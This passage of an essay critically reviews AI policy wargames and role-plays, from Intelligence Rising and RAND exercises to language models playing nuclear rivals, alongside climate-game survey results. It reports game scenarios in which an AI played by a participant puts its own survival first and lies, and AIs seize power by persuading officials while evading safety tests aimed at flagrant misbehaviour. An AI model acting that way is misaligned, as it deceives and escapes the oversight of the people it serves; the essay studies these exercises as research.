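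However, they also state that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted first. The limit of two policy actions slows governments further. A real government's departments can work on privacy, weapons and advanced AI at the same time, but a government in the game gets no more policy actions in two years than a company does. The games show that people who know the subject can still fail to plan ahead under these conditions, but not how slow a real government would be.

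The comparison between the United States and China has a similar weakness. According to the facilitators, China was generally more consistent and more successful at coordinating work on safe AI, largely because it could easily nationalise its companies. But when US players tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator made them pass extra checks that represented opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The United States also had to hold elections, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president tended to end badly. The paper mentions no comparable obstacles for China. Most of the people playing Chinese leaders were from Europe or North America, and the facilitators admit that players could be confident in a role without portraying it accurately.

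These rules affect what players learn about freedom. Courts, legislatures and elections appear mainly as obstacles to a safety plan, and no score records what citizens gain from them, so a group could easily conclude that concentrated power is safer. The paper says that nationalisation, especially with an international agreement, gave players the best chance of winning. It recommends that governments, including the US government, prepare legal options for taking over AI companies, with "ample safeguards". That recommendation may be sensible, but the game is poor support for it because it never shows the benefits of those safeguards.

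### Treaties that come too late

Races often led to negotiations in the last turns, but under time pressure the two governments usually failed to agree on terms. When they did sign an agreement, someone often broke it, and cyberattacks or fighting followed in the final minutes. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. A few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons. Fighting never improved an ending, since it destroyed data centres, left fewer researchers and gave everyone a reason to hurry.

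Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw few treaties in the games. After an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply or cheat. How easily a party could cheat depended on how much work players had put into verification. Usually at least one party cheated, but with four parties this doesn't take much dishonesty. If each independently keeps its word 84 per cent of the time, at least one will cheat in about half of all agreements. Players also get the idea of cheating from being asked, and cheating in a game takes no resources, while a real government would need laboratories, staff and a way to hide them.

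The victory conditions also encourage this behaviour. Governments can win by accumulating soft, hard or cyber power, and the paper describes the game as implicitly zero-sum, with one side's gain being another's loss. Deception is to be expected in such a game, as the paper says. But whether developing advanced AI really is zero-sum is one of the main disagreements in the debate about an AI race.

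In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option to delay, but no team ever did so because of imminent safety concerns. Many of these players already knew about AI safety, and some had spent the session lecturing governments about it. The patchy records matter less for this result than for others because an exception would have been memorable.

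Still, players choose whether to deploy or wait when the game is about to end. Those who wait may never see what their system does, and those who deploy don't have to live with the consequences if it goes wrong. SIGNAL had a similar problem because players knew which round was the last. Organisers could test this explanation by playing two more turns after the first deployment and telling the players in advance.

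### Pausing early

Players did better when they paused before anyone reached AGI, because they had time to check that the systems were safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say such pauses often prevented catastrophe, but describe them as perhaps less realistic. In the earlier games, Avin and colleagues found that players reached agreements more easily when they began cooperating early or recognised a common threat, for example after a major accident. They also noticed that in almost all games players kept pursuing more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and previous advances had proved dangerous.

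The contrast between teams that paused early and teams that never delayed at the end suggests that it is easier to give up a system nobody has built than to leave a finished one unused while a rival catches up. A government that wanted a pause would therefore do better to agree on it, and on how to check it, well before the decisive stage.

The value of a pause in the game depends on the technology tree, where teams complete safety research projects by assigning people to them. In reality, nobody knows how long the research will take or whether a pause would be long enough. The published rules also do not score what people lose while they wait, such as medical treatments that arrive later. A pause is worth little if research continues in secret, so someone has to inspect the laboratories. In the game, verification mainly makes cheating harder, and players do not have to decide how much access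 inspectors should have or who supervises them.

### A promise to leave other states alone

The facilitators came to believe that good endings often depend on a guarantee that whoever first builds radically transformative AI will let other states govern themselves. Without one, a government that is losing may see its rival's success as the end of its own independence and prefer to risk a war. Some groups did very thorough safety work and still failed because the side that was behind started a conflict to stop its rival's values from becoming permanent. Over the years, the facilitators grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory if Western states kept their autonomy.

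Such a promise would be hard to enforce, because the winner might be powerful enough to ignore it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that developers would have to build technical restrictions into the system, and that other governments would have to verify them. A state would then have to open its most sensitive project to its main rival. If the winner forbade others to build their own systems, they might have to rely on the winner's AI, and a Chinese system might come with censorship and close monitoring of individuals.

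The guarantee also protects states, but not necessarily the people who live in them. It requires democratic and authoritarian governments to accept each other's existence indefinitely. Such a treaty might prevent a war that kills billions, but it could also help preserve the kind of lasting tyranny that Caplan fears, with the approval of the democracies. The game deserves credit for making players face part of this trade-off between freedom and safety. But the teams negotiating the terms represent governments and companies, and nobody plays the citizens who would live under those terms.

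The designers left them out partly for practical reasons. In the free-form period, the designers tried including actors who could neither do advanced AI research nor directly govern it, and found that these players had little to do and seldom changed the outcome. These trials are not good evidence that voters and campaigners have little power over AI, although that may be true, because a facilitator who thinks they are weak will tend to rule that their actions fail. Avin and colleagues listed the focus on powerful actors as a limitation in 2020.

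### A technology tree that runs fast

The designers set AI progress in the game to be faster than their own median estimates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be faster than they had expected, and that a short timeline kept world politics recognisable. In 2020, Avin and colleagues had also argued that role-play is best at exploring large and uncertain changes, that a faster story is more exciting, and that decision-makers need to prepare if AI could transform the world within decades.

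A critic could reasonably call this steering, because the designers chose the speed for its effect on players' beliefs. The choice also fits the game's declared purpose, since the first aim on CSER's page is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". This criticism differs from the general objection that a game assumes its conclusion, because the designers picked an assumption that differed from their own best guess.

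They reply, reasonably, that they never meant to convince players that the game's timeline was accurate, and that they tell players about the bias in every debrief. A few minutes of explanation probably can't undo the impression left by four hours of play, especially given Parson's warning about how vivid these exercises are. But players who hear about the bias can at least take it into account.

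The other answer is that real AI progress caught up with the game. The designers report, with some embarrassment, that the accelerated pace turned out to be more accurate than the one they had expected. The paper does not compare the technology tree with real events level by level, but later events support the designers. For example, the tree includes automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, and in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability.

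Like the designers, other people had expected slower progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI's scores on the benchmark questions that came due in 2024 or 2025.

Sessions of Intelligence Rising often cover ten to fourteen years. A game that began in 2020 would be finishing its third turn at the end of 2026, with two to four turns left. So far, a player who left an early session expecting rapid progress has had a better forecast than the designers' own estimates would have provided. But the most important part of the timeline, AI that changes society as much as the steam engine did, has not yet arrived.

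This makes the steering less harmful, but it doesn't justify the method. The designers would have given players the same push if AI had stalled in 2021. A correct guess about speed is also no evidence for the game's other assumptions, such as zero-sum rivalry or separate safety rolls, yet players who recognise the pace from the news may start to trust the ending as well. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) draws a similarly unsupported conclusion by presenting the simulations as validation of growing alarm about runaway competition, since the simulations show how people behaved under rules that already contained such competition.

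The game's choice of companies has held up less well than its speed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models in late 2026, but the game's usual companies include only Google's parent, Alphabet. The designers included Microsoft mainly because it had invested in OpenAI, and they treat start-ups as outside shocks. They acknowledge that they did not model the rise of companies that publish their models for anyone to use. Anyone can download the weights of these models without stealing them, so a treaty between two governments and two companies would leave out much of what a real one has to cover.

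### Did players change their minds?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that "big changes in players' beliefs are possible", which they had not expected when they began. In their view, playing made it normal to discuss transformative AI in professional settings where people might otherwise dismiss it as speculation. They think players also became humbler about planning, because other teams kept getting in their way, and better understood why governments and companies act as they do. Some learned how much AI depends on computing power and cybersecurity.

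All this is plausible, but the claim is only that big changes in belief are possible, which a single player could show. The paper does not report how many players changed their beliefs, by how much or for how long. The authors describe these as impressions from talking to players during and just after games. Players who enjoyed the game are likely to say something encouraging about it to an enthusiastic host, and are more likely than bored players to stay behind and talk.

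The facilitators also have a stake in the answer. They designed and ran the game, selected the findings and wrote the paper, and clients paid for 22 of the 43 games. They disclose this and often worked without pay, so there is no reason to suspect dishonesty. But people who have spent years on a project can sincerely see more change than there is.

The players' backgrounds make the claim harder to interpret. People who already work on AI risk can hardly become much more convinced that transformative AI is possible, though they could still change their minds about treaties or China. A civil servant new to the subject could change their views more, but might also find the whole scenario absurd. Because such newcomers were a minority in most sessions, the study provides little evidence about the audience the designers most want to reach.

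Some of the apparent changes in players' views may have come from the roles they were playing. The facilitators noticed that players usually worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first turns, and about catastrophe later. The facilitators see this as a sign that the game broadened players' perspectives. But the technology in the game becomes more dangerous every turn, and anyone playing a president would have to respond to it. Somebody would have to ask the players again after the game to find out whether the worry lasted.

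The facilitators' own judgements also affect what they count as learning. Players often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future, and the paper discusses this resistance under common misconceptions. It acknowledges that the players might have been realistic, but suggests they may have lacked imagination and cites the East India Company as a precedent. If facilitators treat accepting the scenario as learning and rejecting it as a blind spot, they will tend to report that the game works.

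The paper documents the facilitators' changes of mind better than anyone else's. All three reported being more concerned that an AI race could cause a war and more aware of how uncertain the future is. But each had run 15 to 20 of the games and had often decided the outcomes. If a facilitator expects the losing side in a race to attack, and therefore rules that its attack succeeds, seeing the result may strengthen that expectation without adding any evidence. Anyone who worked on AI in those years also had reasons outside the games to revise their views, such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after 27 of the 43 games.

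A proper evaluation of the players was supposed to follow. CSER says the team surveys participants before and after the exercise, observes them during play and collects the facilitators' assessments, and that papers based on this work will appear shortly. The October 2024 preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues lists one of them as forthcoming, a study by Lara Mani, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher of how well this kind of role-play works for exploring the future of AI. That study does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

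Judging by the usual group sizes, roughly 400 to 750 people took part in the 43 games, so the team should have had plenty of people to ask. Whether that would be enough for a controlled test depends on the size of the effect the researchers hoped to detect. The delay may have an ordinary cause, such as a lack of time or money, and is not evidence that the results were disappointing.

If the evaluation is published, readers will need to know what the surveys asked as well as how much the answers changed. Three of its four authors are the facilitators, and Mani helped develop the online version. A finding that players expect faster AI progress after the game would show that the accelerated tree had its intended effect. To show that players had learned to reason better about AI, the researchers would need to ask them different questions, such as what might make the game's timeline wrong.

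## AI exercises for officials, company staff and volunteers: reports from organisers and players

Other AI exercises are less well documented than the 43 games of Intelligence Rising. The evidence is mostly organisers' reports and players' blog posts, plus one news story with unnamed sources. These accounts describe what players did but seldom include how many changed their minds. Comparing them shows how strongly the opening scenario affects what a group learns.

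### Playing the AI

The AI Futures Project built an exercise around AI 2027, its 2025 forecast in which AI systems speed up AI research and superhuman AI exists by the end of 2027. The forecast has two endings, one of them disastrous, and the exercise lets players look for others. The organisers invite about a dozen people with experience in fields such as AI and national security. They play roles such as the US president, the Chinese government, the leading AI companies and the AI safety community, and one person plays the AI. Each round lasts half an hour and covers a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable. A facilitator from the project guides the story.

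Steven Adler, an AI researcher, described playing the AI in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He first rolled dice to decide what the AI valued, and got an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over doing what was right for humanity. In Intelligence Rising, the safety roll comes at the end, when a team deploys its system. Rolling at the start lets a player portray the unsolved technical problem during the game, as an AI that can make plans and lie.

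Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than anything a real superintelligence would think of, so the exercise may understate what such a system could do. It may also overstate how readily a system would do it, because a player who has just learned that their character puts self-preservation first will look for dramatic ways to play the part. The game would be dull if the AI quietly got on with its work.

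Adler already took the risk seriously before he played, although his title announces a change of mind. He writes that he, like many AI researchers, believes nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, and the game builds that belief into its rules through dice rolls. His account is good evidence that the exercise can affect such a player, but it doesn't show how someone who thinks the risk is fanciful would react to the same roll.

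Everyone in a session also shares one dice roll, so reports from all twelve players would describe the same outcome. If the dice produced a dangerous AI two times in three, a figure chosen only for illustration, three sessions in a row would all feature one about 30 per cent of the time. Someone who had heard only about those three sessions might think that the game, or the world, allowed no other outcome.

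### A cautious America and a cautious China

One participant has played two variants. In the first, the US government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the participant expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it would accept neither an existential catastrophe nor American dominance of AI. The other players acted as they expected the real companies and governments to act, and the AIs won easily.

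The participant attributes the difference to bargaining power. If the United States proposes a pause, it gives up a race it would probably win, so China gains from almost any deal that promises it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal in the first game, even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it against the United States. China has much less computing power, and if it is the one seeking a pause, it has little to offer an American government that is ahead and unafraid of losing control.

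Together, the sessions suggest that a pause depends on whether the leader wants one. Someone who attended only one session might conclude instead that treaties work, if it was the first, or that they are hopeless, if it was the second. The combined lesson is still tentative, because each ending comes from a single session and the players drew the AI's goals separately each time. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. One of the organisers thought China could have pressed for a deal earlier and more boldly.

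In the second game, the AIs gained much of their power by persuasion. Everyone important had come to rely on AI advisers, and the AIs exploited every quarrel between humans. The American companies missed the problem because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. The participant was not sure that real systems would be so persuasive. A role-play can't settle the question, because a person playing a minister has to pretend that a superhuman adviser has won them over, or the facilitator has to rule that it has.

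### RAND's meetings of the principals

RAND's exercise about the Los Angeles attack is part of its Day After AGI series. The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world whose politics and technology otherwise resemble today's.

Fifty people played in the four runs, according to Smith and colleagues' figures for each session. Only 17 were current or former US officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. The exercises are therefore better evidence of how policy analysts imagine a cabinet meeting than of how a cabinet would behave.

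These players accepted many restrictions, and became more willing to take disruptive measures because they feared further attacks. They wanted the shutdowns in every run, but doubted the government could carry them out. They also sought to isolate critical infrastructure from possible attack, and thought suspect data centres should be isolated regardless of who was behind the attack. Their ideas for dealing with the rogue AI itself ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

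Players disagreed most about what the public should do. In two runs, some thought civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines, while others warned that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. The players did not reach a consensus in either run. In all four runs, at least some players wanted a plan to keep AI research going during the attack, because they expected to need AI for defence. So players who were ready to switch off other people's robots in an emergency did not necessarily want to restrict AI developers.

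Smith and colleagues report the number of runs in which a subject came up but no votes, so a measure that everyone supported can look the same as one that two people pushed for. The design also shaped the conclusions. The scenario hid the attacker's identity in the first turn, and players in every run then asked for better ways to identify attackers. RAND assumed that US policy on AGI will probably develop through crises, so most of the session is about emergency powers. Players considered what might have prevented the attack only when a facilitator asked them to work backwards.

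RAND plans to rerun the scenario with some of these assumptions changed, for example by letting players trace the attack quickly. If players still asked for the same shutdowns, their ignorance would seem a less likely reason. A later report in the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), covers ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. There were fewer of the European sessions that Shamir and colleagues describe, but each included 15 to 20 senior officials, so they are a better guide to how people in office talk about such a crisis.

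### What OpenAI has confirmed

Companies rehearse too, but they publish much less about it. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, 9 October) that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen if a catastrophe turned the public and politicians against them. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. The planners assumed that Democrats in Congress would move fast to shut down AI, but expected a shutdown to be difficult because much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure and anyone can already download many capable models.

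Later that day, Wilkins (2026) retold the story for Futurism in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*. The headline named only OpenAI, and the summary called the exercises "Pentagon-style war games". Curi had mentioned the Pentagon only as an example of how common scenario planning is.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company holds preparedness exercises in which teams work through a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. OpenAI has not confirmed that a public revolt is among them. That claim comes from Curi's unnamed sources, who may well be right. Anthropic declined to comment. Nobody has published the exercises' rules, players or results.

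It would be useful to know who plays the public. Curi writes that the planning is mainly about educating members of Congress, and that executives want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after the first disaster. RAND's players treated a shutdown as a tool they might need. In a company's exercise, players may be trying to avoid a shutdown, so employees could draw the opposite lesson from the same cyberattack.

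### Campaigners, students and a journalist

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play a version of the AI 2027 exercise rewritten for them. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes four rounds over three hours, with roles that included governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners, funders and the media. The story began in January 2029, as China introduced an AI-run system for raising caged chickens domestically and in parts of Africa. After the second round, American companies developed AGI.

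The campaigners fared badly in the game. They organised mass protests in Africa against the new farms, but shoppers cared more about the price of chicken. The United States banned cultivated meat by executive order in the first round, and later froze or revoked the charitable status of some advocacy groups after meat producers lobbied against them. Vegan employees of an AI company went on strike over its work for farms and briefly succeeded, but AGI then made them replaceable and the government ordered the company to fire them. One donor also tried to assassinate the president.

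In Intelligence Rising and RAND's exercise, players take the roles of people who impose emergency restrictions, while in the Warsaw game some players were subject to them and lost their funding, their jobs or their right to organise. These players faced the trade-off between freedom and safety as a citizen might, although the government in the game was often protecting its position in the AI race rather than anyone's safety.

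Sentient Futures asked the players for candid reflections and published paraphrases of some of them. One player thought the usual methods of social movements had "lost all potency", and left more convinced that the time to influence the future for animals was running out. Another said the animal groups had been badly underprepared. The organisers had hoped for such changes of view about strategy, but they are little evidence of whether the players now thought AI more dangerous.

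The organisers also noticed that every run ended with the United States and China heading towards war. This is weak evidence about the real world, because all the runs derived from the same exercise about an AI race and the organisers describe their starting scenario as an amateur forecast. They said they would make players use more of their actions on animals next time. The day after the Warsaw game, an assassin killed the American activist Charlie Kirk. The organisers cite this among the reasons the game's wilder events felt less implausible afterwards, but a coincidence like that can make a whole scenario seem more credible than it deserves.

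A Dutch megagame had a broader group of players and a less specialised aim. *Age of Intelligence*, from the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA), describes a session on 3 December 2024 in which thirty students, teachers and other staff played for three hours. Five teams, representing countries and technology companies, began with unequal resources and negotiated over nine rounds. When a cyberattack grounded the world's aircraft, the teams could no longer send their representatives across the room, so players experienced the restriction physically as well as reading about it.

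Two people played outside the teams, one as an environmental activist and the other as an investigative journalist who could expose questionable deals. The designers of Intelligence Rising had found that players without direct power over AI had little to do, and giving such a player deals to expose is one possible solution. One participant remarked that it is easy to let your morals slide when there are material goals to achieve. Nguyen's theory predicts this experience, and it is useful for an ethics class, but we can't tell from it whether the player will resist the temptation better next time.

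### Who writes about a session

Accounts like these are good evidence that a game can change a player's thinking, but much weaker evidence of how often it does. If a player describes how an alliance collapsed and what that made them think, we know that the game can prompt that thought, and we may learn which rule or event prompted it. Players also notice flaws that organisers overlook, as did the participant who doubted that AI would be so persuasive.

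Players who write about a game differ from other players in several ways. Suppose 100 people play, and the game changes the minds of 20. If half of those 20 write about it, but only one in twenty of the others does, ten posts will come from people who changed their minds and four from people who didn't. About 71 per cent of the posts would then report a change, although only 20 per cent of the players changed their minds.

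People who write about these exercises also tend to be free to talk and to have an audience already interested in AI. The participant who played the two variants did not say who else was there or which role they had played, because the session followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Serving officials have even more reason to stay silent. A civil servant who found the exercise ridiculous is therefore especially unlikely to appear in the record, though organisers most need to know that person's reaction.

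Players who write afterwards must also reconstruct what they used to think, and after a vivid game they may remember their earlier views as more naive than they were. Asking everyone for reflections, as Sentient Futures did, reduces the bias towards people who volunteer them, but it doesn't establish what players believed before the game.

### Language models in the players' seats

Most of these exercises need a room, a trained facilitator and a dozen busy people. Language models could replace some of these people. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in war games and argues that such systems are rapidly approaching the level of human experts in strategic planning.

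Matlin and colleagues sort games by how freely the players can act and how freely the referee can rule. In chess, the rules fix both the moves available and their results. In Diplomacy, a board game about alliances in Europe, players bargain in their own words but fixed rules decide the battles. In an early version of the Prussian officers' war game, officers could only move pieces, while an umpire judged the results. Players and referees both have a free hand in Model United Nations, the seminar games that armies use and most role-plays about AI. They observe that computers had little to offer this last kind of game until language models could propose moves and describe consequences in ordinary prose.

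In the clearest example of what happens when models replace human players, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could contradict the announcement. The 30 options ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident made an action more aggressive than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

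Models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost every game. In a blog post, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne adds that when a model used them, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Deliberate strategic bombing of cities happened once. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never used any of the eight options for giving ground, from a minimal concession to surrender.

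A known ending seems to make both people and models more reckless. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three quarters of those with one, sometimes by launching a sudden nuclear strike after long restraint. Human players of SIGNAL also used nuclear weapons more when the last round was included, and nobody in Intelligence Rising held back a finished system for safety reasons.

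Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame training texts that contain a lot of deterrence theory and much less about backing down. Reddie is also one of the researchers behind SIGNAL. League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, found that their models took peaceful ways out until the game's objectives changed. They suggest that the game's goals, not the models' character, drive escalation. They had only three cases and a few runs of each, but Payne's results with deadlines are consistent with their explanation. Both explanations could be true, since a game's rules may bring out a habit learned in training. Newer models have since replaced the three that Payne tested.

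If a model plays a rival president who never concedes anything, a student could conclude that offering concessions is naive. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that leading models also play simplified AI races more extremely, and with less variety, than people do. Many classes playing against the same model might therefore all learn the same lesson from an opponent that resembles few real governments.

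Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever run a free-form war game as a professional does. That is a risky prediction, given how fast models are improving. Her better argument is that a model could outplay every official in the room and still be a poor substitute for one of them. People bring grudges against the facilitator, favour their friends and forget things, and real crises involve the same kinds of behaviour.

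A group can also keep its human players and add AI agents to work with them. *Snow Globe* (2025), an article on the CIA's website, describes a trial that paired six people with AI agents that each had a preset temperament. The people still made decisions and could talk to each other, so a strange suggestion from an agent became something to discuss.

### A referee nobody can question

*Rehearsing the Future* describes an exercise in which a single player takes a role in an election crisis full of misinformation and has to pursue secret objectives with limited resources while keeping the public's trust. A language model writes the story, controls the other characters and decides the results of the player's actions. One of the creators had taken part in exercises on pandemics and AI. The post argues that in-person sessions take so much time and organisation that they are practical mostly for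 elites, and it expresses the hope of adapting them for broader communities.

The case for wider access is strong. Facilitators took almost four years to run the 43 games of Intelligence Rising for several hundred people, and a computer program could reach as many in a day. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that giving more people access to this kind of analysis would bring more diverse ideas into foreign policy. A program also keeps the rules from distracting players. War Room reports that at the US Army War College, learning the rules of rigid war games had crowded out the lessons the games were supposed to teach.

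But the player has to take the model's rulings on trust. Suppose someone tries to calm the election crisis by ordering social media companies to delete false posts. The public might be relieved, or might suspect a cover-up and trust the government less. Either outcome assumes an answer to whether censorship works, but the player sees only a convincing paragraph about what happened next. In a game played in person, a colleague could object that real voters would be furious, whereas here the same system plays the voters and judges the policy.

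Human facilitators also have hidden assumptions, but a model's are easier to examine in one respect. Organisers can submit the same order a hundred times and count how often trust rises, which would be impractical with a human umpire. They can also swap the parties or use a different model. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) draws on traditional war-game refereeing for ways to improve AI judges, and cites earlier work on unfairness in models' verdicts and on replacing a single judge with a panel of different models. Agreement within such a panel would be only weak evidence that a verdict is right, because models trained on similar texts may make the same mistake.

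A more cautious design would let players type any order they like but would not let the model decide the outcome. The model could match each order to the nearest action on a published list, and dice with printed odds could settle the result. The game would have fewer surprises, and a few clever ideas would match nothing on the list. But anyone who thought the game too favourable to censors could look up the odds and dispute them.

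## Surveys of players before and after a game

The largest set of surveys in which players answered the same questions before and after a game comes from role-plays about climate change. Climate Interactive, an organisation in Washington, developed the role-plays with researchers at MIT and the University of Massachusetts Lowell. Players must accept limits on what people and companies may do now to avoid harm later, so the surveys are relevant to games about AI, although the danger is different.

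### Negotiating with a climate model

World Climate is a mock round of United Nations climate talks that lasts one and a half to three hours. Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues describe it in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (2018). Players form six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed nations and other developing nations. Each delegation reads a two-page memo on its negotiating goals and public opinion at home, then decides when its emissions will stop growing, when and how fast they will fall, how much it will do for forests, and how much money it will pay into a climate fund or ask from it. After a round of bargaining, one delegate from each team gives a short speech. The facilitator, who plays a senior UN official, enters the pledges into the C-ROADS computer model, which shows the expected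 temperature up to 2100 about a second later.

In the researchers' experience, the first pledges always miss the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, and often lead to about 3.3°C. Many players cut emissions a little and expect the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to fall too. The facilitator explains the mistake by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub. People emit about twice as much carbon dioxide as land and oceans remove. If ten units flow in each year and five drain away, cutting the inflow to eight still leaves the level rising by three a year. The delegations then negotiate once or twice more and finish with a debrief.

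In the Climate Action Simulation, a newer game, most players represent parts of the economy instead of countries. *The Climate Action Simulation* (Rooney-Varga, Kapmeier and colleagues, 2020) describes delegations for conventional energy, renewable energy, energy efficiency, land and farming, and carbon pricing. A sixth, the Climate Hawks, leads the climate movement. The facilitator gives the conventional energy team sweets or snacks, which stand for wealth and can serve as bribes, and gives the Hawks paper and markers for protest signs. The Hawks can't enter any policy into the model, so they have to persuade someone who can. The game usually takes two to four hours and works best with 20 to 50 people, according to Climate Interactive's *Climate Action Simulation* page. Its model, En-ROADS, adds energy supply and demand to the climate calculations and includes delays that players tend to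 forget. For example, a coal plant takes about six years to build and then runs for about thirty, unless a policy closes it early or makes it too expensive.

The two games address several design problems found in games about AI. Like Daybreak, they set everyone a common climate goal, but their delegations also have their own interests to defend. The model shows delayed harm within seconds and produces the same result from the same pledges, whoever runs the session. Its makers have checked C-ROADS against climate records going back to 1850 and against larger models. A player who doubts the result can change the assumption about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and run the pledges again.

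No AI game has a model with that kind of record. The facilitator of Intelligence Rising has to judge how safe a system is, while the facilitator of World Climate can show players a curve that climate scientists would recognise. If players of World Climate change their minds, they are at least responding to good information about the climate. The politics in climate games are as uncertain as in any other game. En-ROADS can calculate how a carbon price affects energy prices and the temperature, but not whether voters would vote out the government that introduced it.

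### What moved in World Climate

Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed players at 39 sessions of World Climate in eight countries between September 2015 and October 2017. The 2,042 participants ranged from pupils aged 11 to people over 75, and included business students, teachers and climate professionals. They filled in one survey up to several days before the game and another up to several days after it. The researchers counted only players who were new to the game and had answered at least 80 per cent of the relevant questions in two surveys that could be matched. Only 42 per cent met these conditions.

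The researchers converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and grouped related questions together. The effect size in the last column is the average change divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. By the paper's convention, 0.3 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| What the questions measured | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people are the main cause of climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
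| Knowledge of the effects of climate change | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understanding of how carbon dioxide builds up | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Urgency (worry, anger, fear, personal importance) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

All six gains are too consistent to be chance, but they are small. A rise of 0.05 on a five-point question is equivalent to one player in five moving up a single step while everyone else gives the same answer as before. Many players' scores had little room to rise because they were already worried about the climate and meant to do something about it before they played.

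Players who began in the lowest third for urgency rose from 0.59 to 0.69, while those in the highest third slipped from 0.88 to 0.87. Rooney-Varga and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling, since people who are already very concerned can hardly become more so, and conclude that the game works well on people who start with little interest. The game may well have a larger effect on doubters, but this comparison can't establish it. A score of 0.88 still leaves some room to rise, and regression to the mean could also explain the difference. Some people in the lowest third will have given lower answers than usual that day, and would have scored higher the second time even without a game. Some in the highest third will have done the opposite. If the game raised everybody's urgency by the average of 0.05, and regression to the mean added about 0.05 in the lowest third and removed about 0.05 in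 the highest, the results would look almost exactly as they do. The changes in hope and intention to act show the same symmetry around the average.

The results for Americans who opposed government regulation of free markets are more persuasive, because the researchers grouped these players by their politics and not by their first scores. They made up about 40 per cent of the American players. Before the game, their average score on whether people cause climate change was 0.65, against 0.86 for Americans who favoured regulation. Afterwards the scores were 0.82 and 0.91, so the gap had shrunk by more than half. The gap in urgency halved, from 0.06 to 0.03.

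Rooney-Varga and colleagues go further and report no statistically significant difference between the two groups after play. This finding depends on an unusually strict threshold. Because they ran 104 tests, they counted a result as significant only if chance would produce it less than about once in 2,000 tries. This is a sensible way to avoid false positives, but it makes a real difference easy to miss. The remaining gap in urgency would arise by chance about four times in a thousand, which most researchers would take as a sign that the groups still differed.

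The paper does not report whether these players still opposed regulation after the game, which would be more useful to know for technology governance. It uses their answers about regulation only to sort them.

### Feelings and facts

World Climate's designers wanted to test whether people will act once they have the facts, a common assumption in science communication. The surveys gave this assumption little support. Players whose sense of urgency or hope rose most also had the largest increases in their intention to act and their wish to learn more. Players who had learned the most facts showed no such pattern. In written answers, an undergraduate in Lowell was "surprised how angry I became", and a high-school student in Miami felt "alarmed but hopeful".

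This result could be misleading because players rated their own urgency and intention on the same form, and someone who left in an excited mood would probably have marked both higher. Excitement doesn't help with a factual question about carbon dioxide, so knowledge would appear unrelated to intention even if it mattered in the long run.

If feelings are what motivate players, designers of AI games have reason to be careful. A facilitator could make players more determined to act by frightening them, even with an unrealistic scenario. The fear in World Climate follows from a calculation players can inspect, but in a game about rogue AI it may follow from a dice roll the designer invented. Surveys would show the same increase in urgency in both cases.

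### Did players come to support tighter rules?

Hardly any of this research measures policy preferences. The World Climate survey asked players how likely they were to cut their own emissions, talk about climate change, or take political action in support of climate policy. It didn't specify a policy, so someone who planned to campaign for research grants could give the same answer as someone who planned to campaign for a ban on petrol cars.

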